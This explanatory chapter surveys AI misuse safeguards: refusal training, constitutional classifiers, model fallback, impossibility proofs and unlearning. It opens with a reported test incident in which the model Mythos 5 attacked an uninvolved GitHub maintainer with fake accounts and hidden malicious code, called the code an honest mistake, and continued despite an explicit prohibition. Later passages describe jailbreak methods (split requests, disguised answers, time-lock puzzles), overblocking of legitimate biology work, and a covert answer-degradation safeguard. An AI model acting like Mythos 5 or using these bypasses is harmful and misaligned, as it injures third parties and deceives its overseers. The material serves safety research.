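The calculation also applies to an agent that runs thousands of times a day with no attacker involved. Refusal training mostly covers users who ask for something harmful, and such a request gives the model an obvious moment to decline. But an agent can drift into a harmful act in the middle of a legitimate assignment.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. The models, which included Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected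 real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then inferred that the target system took software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project there whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The model opened an account, submitted a change with malicious code hidden in it, and emailed the maintainer to urge approval. An outside developer spotted the code and warned about it. Mythos 5 called it an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to put it back, while other messages supported the change. It stopped only when the run reached its length limit.

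The maintainer never approved the change, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. The instructions for some challenges also mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 attempted the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with these instructions.

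In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. One possible innocent explanation was that the model had misunderstood where it was. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task an agent periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, produced such a summary, and added as many as 16 pieces of information to it. Each one suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, or that the internet connection was real. With each edited summary, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, using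 a simulator to supply the results of its actions, and separately asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

The answers changed with the evidence, and after about four edits Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 edits in place, it went on with the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that developers would normally put such an order in the system prompt or the user's message, where it might carry more weight. Even so, 12% is a high failure rate for an explicit prohibition.

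Other models had the same gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

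Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 often justified itself with inferences that didn't follow. For example, it found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers identified, in any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the task to continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favours finishing tasks, though they had no access to the details of that training. A monitor that checks the model's reasoning for signs of bad intent may accept these invalid arguments.

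Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 broadly similar simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was a one-off. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it didn't try.

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
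|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
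| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last two rows have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly declined on principle. GPT-5.5 mostly judged that the attack wouldn't work, so its zero may reflect limited ability or limited access, and a more skilled model with the same disposition could score much worse. The results also suggest that earlier tests can be misleading. Before the incident, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's general behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but in these scenarios Mythos 5 attempted an attack between seven and eight times as often as Opus 4.8.

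XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests improved training may have helped its newer models do better, while AISI can't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised a test. AISI has some grounds for doubt, because Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have been less careful because it thought the results of its actions were fabricated. It said so, correctly, in 89% of its runs, but it might be no more careful if it believed the results were real. In either case, the targets were outside its instructions.

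These results all come from cybersecurity challenges with the usual filters off, and the rates probably don't apply to an assistant that pays invoices. But even a low rate can make an attempted attack likely over many runs. If Mythos 5.1's 0.3% rate held for independent runs of this kind, there would be a 95% chance of at least one attempt in 1,000 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the safety training may have generalised well to direct questions and poorly to long, difficult tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young made a very similar criticism of questionnaire-style tests on preliminary evidence, and here the same model in the same situation gave one answer and did the opposite. In Mythos 5's case, the missing control was a limit on authority. The test gave the model the internet connection it used, so the model didn't break out of anything. AISI has since stopped allowing internet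 access as standard in its cyber tests.

### The case for refusal

Refusal training is still worth the effort, and the same simulated scenarios offer some evidence for it. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 faced the same kinds of tasks with the same kinds of tools, but one attempted an attack in 60% of runs and the other in 0.3%. The difference came from the models. Even if recognition of the test explains much of it, a disposition that varies by a factor of 200 is worth trying to shape.

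Refusal training is also inexpensive, since the developer pays for it once and it adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer. It stops most people who would misuse a model casually, because few of them will fine-tune it or write a thousand variations of a request. The four models in Guo and colleagues' table responded safely to 94–100% of the AdvBench requests before the researchers altered them.

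Models trained to refuse also turn away legitimate users, and the training can make them worse at other tasks. Son and colleagues found that models became substantially worse at general tasks when they were taught to refuse unsafe requests before they were taught to refuse unanswerable ones, but kept their skills when the order was reversed.

The model can also weigh context, which a fixed rule can't. Suppose an employee of the diagnostics company asks the office assistant for an email that tells customers to confirm their passwords through a link. The email might be for the security team's staff training exercise or for fraud. The conversation, which the model already has as input, often contains clues, such as an earlier question about how to imitate a bank.

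The skill involved is writing a polite business letter. No developer could remove it and still have an assistant worth selling, and taking away the mail tool wouldn't help, because the employee can copy the text into another program. Harassment, forged references and much ordinary fraud also put common skills to bad use, so developers can only control the judgement about that use, whether the model or a separate classifier makes it. Occasional mistakes are also tolerable for such harms. A model that writes one fraudulent letter for every thousand requests saves a thief a few minutes' work, but the same failure rate on requests for help with a biological weapon could be disastrous.

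## Classifiers that block requests or pass them to a weaker model

Refusal training leaves the decision about a harmful request to the same model that an attacker is trying to persuade. A developer can instead give that decision to a separate classifier, usually a smaller model, which scores the request or the answer and blocks it if the score is too high.

### Training a classifier from written rules

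*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the user's prompt before the main model starts to answer, and another reads the answer as the model writes it.

The "constitution" lists in ordinary English what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model then writes requests and answers in each category. Software translates and rephrases these examples and disguises some with known jailbreaks. The developers add a large pool of harmless text so that the classifiers also learn what not to block. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples without retraining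 the main model.

After each token of the answer, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful:

$$s_k = p(y = 1 \mid t_1, \dots, t_k)$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_k$ are the tokens so far, and $y = 1$ means that the whole answer is harmful. If $s_k$ rises above a threshold $\tau$, the system stops the answer. The system can't take back what the user has already read, so the classifier has to recognise a harmful answer early.

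Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. Because harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate on legitimate requests can block far more of them than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of which seek help with a weapon, and the classifier catches 95 of those. If it also blocks 0.38% of the rest, it stops about 38,000 legitimate requests, or 400 for every harmful one it catches. Cutting that rate to 0.05% reduces the number to about 5,000.

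### Paying people to break it

Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.

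They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would extract answers to ten weapons-related questions. About 183 took part actively and spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. This was a failure of complete mediation, since the classifier judged correctly but the surrounding code left a way past it.

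Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% against a model with refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The rate for the helpful-only model was low because many attackers had changed the meaning of the question to get it through, so the answers were of little use even without safeguards.

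The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version, with rules only for chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of a set of machine-generated attacks, but no human attackers had targeted it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could split a request into pieces scattered through a longer text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who had not seen the question. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

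The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the question. This was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of it to screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which reads the main model's internal activity instead of its text:

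$$p_{\text{probe}} = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

The list $\psi_t$ holds the activity at token $t$, $W$ holds one learned weight for each number in the list, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The main model has already computed $\psi_t$, so the probe adds little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word doesn't stop an answer.

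The table compares the four designs. An attack is "serious" if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious attacks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
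| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses less compute, but the gain in security is less certain because attackers found so few serious attacks. If the final system had been as easy to break as the first, attackers would have been expected to find about 3.7 serious attacks in 198,000 independent attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result also depends on who is attacking. None of the paid participants found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

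### Sending the request to a weaker model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. Its classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to an older, weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and tells the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

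Fallback to a weaker model removes the stronger model's abilities for one request. This resembles attenuation in capability security, except that the decision to apply it is made by a classifier that can misjudge the text, rather than by fixed code.

A simple calculation shows why fallback lets a developer be more cautious. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $H$ the harm that blocking would prevent if it is, and $B$ the loss to a legitimate user if it isn't. Blocking is the better choice when $pH > (1-p)B$, which gives

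$$p > \frac{B}{B + H}$$

If $H$ is 10,000 times $B$, the system should block any request with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. With fallback, a legitimate user still gets an answer from the weaker model. If that is only a tenth as bad for the user as getting no answer, the cut-off drops to about one in 100,000. However, $H$ also shrinks if the weaker model gives an attacker some of the same help. Fallback's protection comes only from the difference in what the two models can do and from the weaker model's own safeguards.

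Anthropic had also planned a hidden safeguard. According to company documents quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would give less effective help with developing advanced AI models, without switching models or telling anyone. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison reported on June 11 that Anthropic had apologised after an outcry and made the safeguard visible. Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning about fail-safe defaults applies here, because a user who doesn't know that an answer has been made worse has no reason to complain and may rely on it.

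### The suspension of Fable 5

Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. Anthropic acknowledged, however, that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

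*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that the hacking abilities of other companies' models worried him too.

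Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only approved organisations could use it. A letter imposing export controls followed in the early evening, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

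The order required government approval before any foreign national could use the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In effect, Anthropic had to check users' nationality, but it had no reliable way to do so and could comply only by suspending access for everyone.

Government officials mainly objected to how Anthropic had behaved. In *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), one official said the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic replied that it had not refused to resolve the issue and that the government had approved the release. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export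 limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos.

Anthropic disputed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending their own software normally ask. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the government was relying on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

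The two sides disagreed about what the bypass had exposed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same tasks to less capable models. Several of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

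If that is right, the jailbreak gave almost no uplift. If the classifier had caught the requests, the system would have passed them to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and its test covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. Even with little uplift, the jailbreak showed that the classifier can fail, and officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. To settle the matter, someone would have to try the same method on tasks that only a model of this class can do. Anthropic said the method exposed no such abilities.

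Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. If 1% of attempts got through and each was independent of the others, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. Anthropic said, however, that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. It also said that government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

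### The safety margin and a scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied on what it calls a safety margin. Requests range from clearly harmless, such as fixing a display bug, through ambiguous, such as looking for vulnerabilities, to clearly harmful, such as building a chain of exploits. The classifier's boundary lies well inside the harmless part of this range, so it blocks many requests that are probably fine. A jailbreak that moves the boundary a little exposes only requests in the margin, and an attacker has to move it much further to reach the harmful ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier release, and judged that Amazon's researchers had reached only low-risk work within it.

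A wide margin works as long as jailbreaks shift the boundary gradually. A universal jailbreak gives access to the whole subject at once, so the margin gives no protection if someone finds one.

The margin also means that outsiders can't tell how bad a jailbreak is just from hearing that one exists. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began to draft a shared way of rating severity, based on four criteria:

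| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes specialist knowledge to find | It is already widely known online |

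The first criterion measures uplift relative to freely available models, and Amazon's finding would score low on it if Anthropic's tests are right. As those models improve, the same jailbreak will score lower, although the help it gives an attacker is no less dangerous. A low score therefore means that this one model adds little to the danger, which may not be what a government most wants to know.

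### Blocked biology

Caution caused the most problems in biology. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and the company launched it with almost all biology requests blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the classifiers, some sessions stopped mid-task, and the blocking became a running joke.

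Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on August 7, 2026, announced a change that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the constitution with outside advice to describe harmless uses in much more detail, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. This improved the estimate of $p$ in the earlier calculation. A better estimate can reduce both kinds of mistake, whereas moving the threshold reduces one kind but increases the other.

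The 85% figure counts fallbacks and doesn't measure missed harm. Anthropic reported only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to a newer model, Claude Opus 5. At the diagnostics company, an employee could therefore ask Fable 5 to explain a blood test, but a scientist who asked how a virus enters human cells would probably still get the weaker model. A better classifier can't do much about this, because the text of a request doesn't show who sent it.

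The earlier system, which had a 0.05% refusal rate, screened only for a narrow class of weapons-related content. Fable 5's classifiers cover whole fields, such as biology, in which legitimate and harmful work overlap. A share of sessions can't be compared directly with a share of requests, but Fable 5's classifiers clearly disrupted users' work much more.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

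Several mathematical results suggest that no filter can be perfect. They rest on different assumptions, and some fit real systems better than others.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with programs, which language models can write. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program might run a long calculation and do damage only if the calculation finishes. To decide whether the program is harmful, a filter would have to determine whether the calculation ever finishes, and no general method can do that.

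The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly hold for real ones. It also rules out only filters that classify every program correctly. A filter can still keep a safety margin by blocking whatever it can't verify, though this also blocks some harmless programs.

Their other argument covers texts of limited length. A harmful text remains harmful in code if the reader can decode it. Suppose that the user and the model could be using any code at all, and that the filter sees only the output. Any text, even a recipe for bread, might then be a weapons recipe in disguise. If $\Sigma^n$ is the set of all texts up to length $n$ and $P$ the set that the filter may safely allow, then

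$$P \in \{\emptyset, \Sigma^n\}$$

The argument that the filter has to block everything or allow everything assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes without mistakes, and that the filter doesn't know which code is in use. Neither assumption holds exactly for the systems Anthropic tested. Disguising the answers made Opus 4 much less accurate, and an exchange classifier can read the user's instructions for the disguise. Glukhov and colleagues reply that such instructions can themselves be programs, and that in general the only way to find out what a program does is to run it. As models become more accurate, the loss of accuracy from disguising answers will offer less protection.

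Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, take up the difference in computing power between a filter and the model it guards. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One kind asks for

$$f(n, r) = r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. Anyone can find the answer by squaring $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in all, and there is no known way to speed this up by sharing the work among many computers. Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut. Take $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. An outsider squares ten times and arrives at 16. The puzzle's maker works out $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, takes the remainder of $2^{10} = 1024$ after division by 60, which is 4, and gets the same answer from $2^4 = 16$. In practice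 the primes have hundreds of digits and $t$ is enormous.

If the solution to a puzzle is the key to a hidden request, a model with enough time to solve it can read the request, but a faster filter can't. Ball and colleagues also show how to hide the puzzle in text that looks ordinary to the filter. A wider safety margin doesn't help, because the filter can't distinguish the disguised prompts from innocent ones and would block both at practically the same rate.

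The theorem proves that there are models no faster filter can protect. The proof uses a model built to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a follow-up in which researchers used a much simpler method to get disguised requests past the filters of several commercial models.

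The proof also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. That is true of a separate classifier, but not of the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' final system, which reads the main model's internal activity after the model has at least partly interpreted the request. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the probe, though the probe may still be insecure. Ball and colleagues' separate result about filtering answers holds even for filters more powerful than the model. It depends on a kind of harm that no efficient filter can recognise from the text, so it is more relevant to a subtly damaging business plan than to a recipe for nerve gas.

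In May 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, published a more general proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. Vassilev concludes that developers should keep finding and fixing weaknesses until finding a new one takes more resources than attackers have. The proofs don't include an estimate of those resources, but the paid attacks provide one. The one serious attack on Cunningham and colleagues' final system took 30 hours to find. That would deter most amateurs, but not the state weapons programmes that Anthropic gives as one reason for its biology safeguards.

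## Removing knowledge by unlearning or by filtering training data

Refusal training and classifiers leave dangerous knowledge in the model's weights, and an attacker who gets past them can use it. Developers can instead try to remove that knowledge by unlearning, which alters a trained model, or try to prevent the model from learning it by filtering the training data.

### Unlearning with RMU

To find out whether unlearning works, researchers need to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry (3,668 in the conference version). WMDP stands for "weapons of mass destruction proxy". The questions cover material close to weapons knowledge, such as earlier steps or separate components, and leave out the most sensitive details. Each has four options, so a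 model that guesses scores about 25%. A model with a low score probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

The same paper introduced an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which scrambles the model's internal activity when the text is about a dangerous subject. It needs two collections of text. The forget set contains the research papers behind the biology questions and cybersecurity material from GitHub, and the retain set contains ordinary Wikipedia articles. The developer picks one layer of the network and draws a random direction $u$, a list of numbers as long as the activity at that layer. The direction stays fixed from then on. Fine-tuning lowers this quantity:

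$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{forget}}\left[\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{retain}}\left[\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the activity at token $t$ in the model being trained, and $h_0(t)$ is the activity at the same token in the original model. The number $c$ sets the target size of the scrambled activity, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the harmless text.

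Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$. The target for dangerous text is then $(6, 8)$. If a sentence about anthrax originally produced $(1, 2)$, it adds $5^2 + 6^2 = 61$ to the total, and training moves its activity towards the target. Training also moves the activity for a sentence about smallpox, originally $(3, 1)$, towards the same target. If training succeeded completely, the later layers would receive identical input for both sentences, so their output would be the same for both. A sentence about bread adds nothing to the total as long as its activity does not change.

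The table shows the scores of three open models, in percent, before and after RMU. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

After unlearning, the models' scores on the targeted questions fell most of the way to chance, while their general knowledge scores barely dropped. When Li and colleagues tried to recover the answers, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity did only slightly better than guessing. An automated jailbreak that worked on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps produced gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. But RMU adjusts the weights of only three layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it may obscure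 knowledge more than it removes it.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a strict definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact only if

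$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organization had dated from 1949, the final weights would not differ in any predictable way.

Nobody can retrain a model in a world with different facts, so Deeb and Roger devised a practical test. It works as follows:

1. Collect facts that are independent of each other, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
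2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 in their experiments).
4. Test it on the remaining fifth, which the fine-tuning did not cover.

If the model answers the held-out questions well, it can't have learned the answers during fine-tuning, so the answers must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger ran this test on RMU and two other unlearning methods, mainly with Llama 3 8B, using historical dates, academic questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Fine-tuning brought back at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

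The 88% figure somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, the retrained model would score 88% of that, or about 62%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, the model would still have recovered about 81% of its knowledge.

Testing unlearning on invented facts might also mislead a developer. Researchers often teach a model fictional information and then check whether they can remove it, but Deeb and Roger's results suggest that knowledge from a short extra round of training is easier to remove than knowledge from the original training, which is the kind that matters here.

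In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) had already suggested that the knowledge survives. They compared RMU with another unlearning method, NPO, and with refusal training, all on Zephyr-7B. They fine-tuned each protected model on ten harmless text samples that did not contain the removed knowledge. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology.

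| Protection | Score with protection | Score after ten harmless samples |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning recovered more knowledge from the model with RMU than from the one with refusal training, although RMU had disturbed the model's internal activity more. RMU did hide the knowledge better from someone reading that activity. When Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers directly from the intermediate layers, they scored 48.2% on the model with refusal training but only 31.8% on the one with RMU.

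In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) restored nearly all of the lost accuracy by fine-tuning on generic web text, often within 100 training steps. They also found that translating or rephrasing questions raised accuracy by up to 1,750%, from 1.0% to 17.8%, on a model that had scored 46.6% before unlearning. Because 17.8% is still below chance, the fine-tuning result is much stronger evidence that the knowledge was still there.

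### Stronger unlearning methods

Later methods hold up better. JensUn, which Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains the model to reply "No idea" to questions about the forgotten facts while keeping its other output probabilities close to the original's. It measures both differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

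Unlike $D_{\text{KL}}$ alone, this measure has a fixed maximum, and its initial adjustment to the model is smaller. If $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the first word of the refusal, the size of that adjustment is $2(1-q)$ with the ordinary measure and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ with the new one. When $q$ is 0.01, the sizes are 1.98 and about 0.05. The ordinary measure therefore makes large changes to the model at the start, before the part of the formula that protects other knowledge has anything to correct.

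Singh and colleagues also made the test harder by asking each question in up to 15 wordings and counting a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. On a set of obscure facts, JensUn reduced accuracy to 0% by this standard. Fine-tuning the model on unrelated topics restored little of the knowledge. So did fine-tuning it on some of the forgotten facts, which is close to Deeb and Roger's test. However, these facts were separate pieces of trivia. Weapons-related biology may be harder to remove because it is a large field whose facts support each other.

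A method called FDCU was tested similarly on WMDP. In *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary unlearning leaves the weights that produce the dangerous answer unchanged and turns previously inactive weights into suppressors, which later fine-tuning easily disturbs. FDCU blocks changes to weights that did not contribute to the dangerous answer, so training has to alter the ones that did.

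To test this, they fine-tuned each unlearned model on a fifth of the forget set. For Qwen2.5-3B, this raised the WMDP biology score from 36.7% to 42.3% when the model had been unlearned with a simple older method that reverses ordinary training, but only from 30.9% to 31.5% with FDCU. However, the score rose only from 31.4% to 32.3% with CIR, an earlier method whose formula for disrupting dangerous knowledge FDCU borrows. Most of the resistance may therefore come from that formula, and the new constraint may add little. An attacker could also collect more text than a fifth of the forget set, or train on exam-style questions, as Deeb and Roger did.

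Results vary widely between methods. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, reports that suppressing one direction in the models' internal activity substantially restored WMDP biology scores after RMU and recovered 64% of the lost score after NPO. The same treatment produced no confirmed recovery with two other methods. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, concludes that no method it reviewed achieves true forgetting, meaning a model equivalent to one trained without the material. Newer methods have made the knowledge harder to recover, but nobody has shown that they meet that standard.

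### Leaving documents out of the training data

Developers can meet the standard by training without the material, if they can find all of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological threats.

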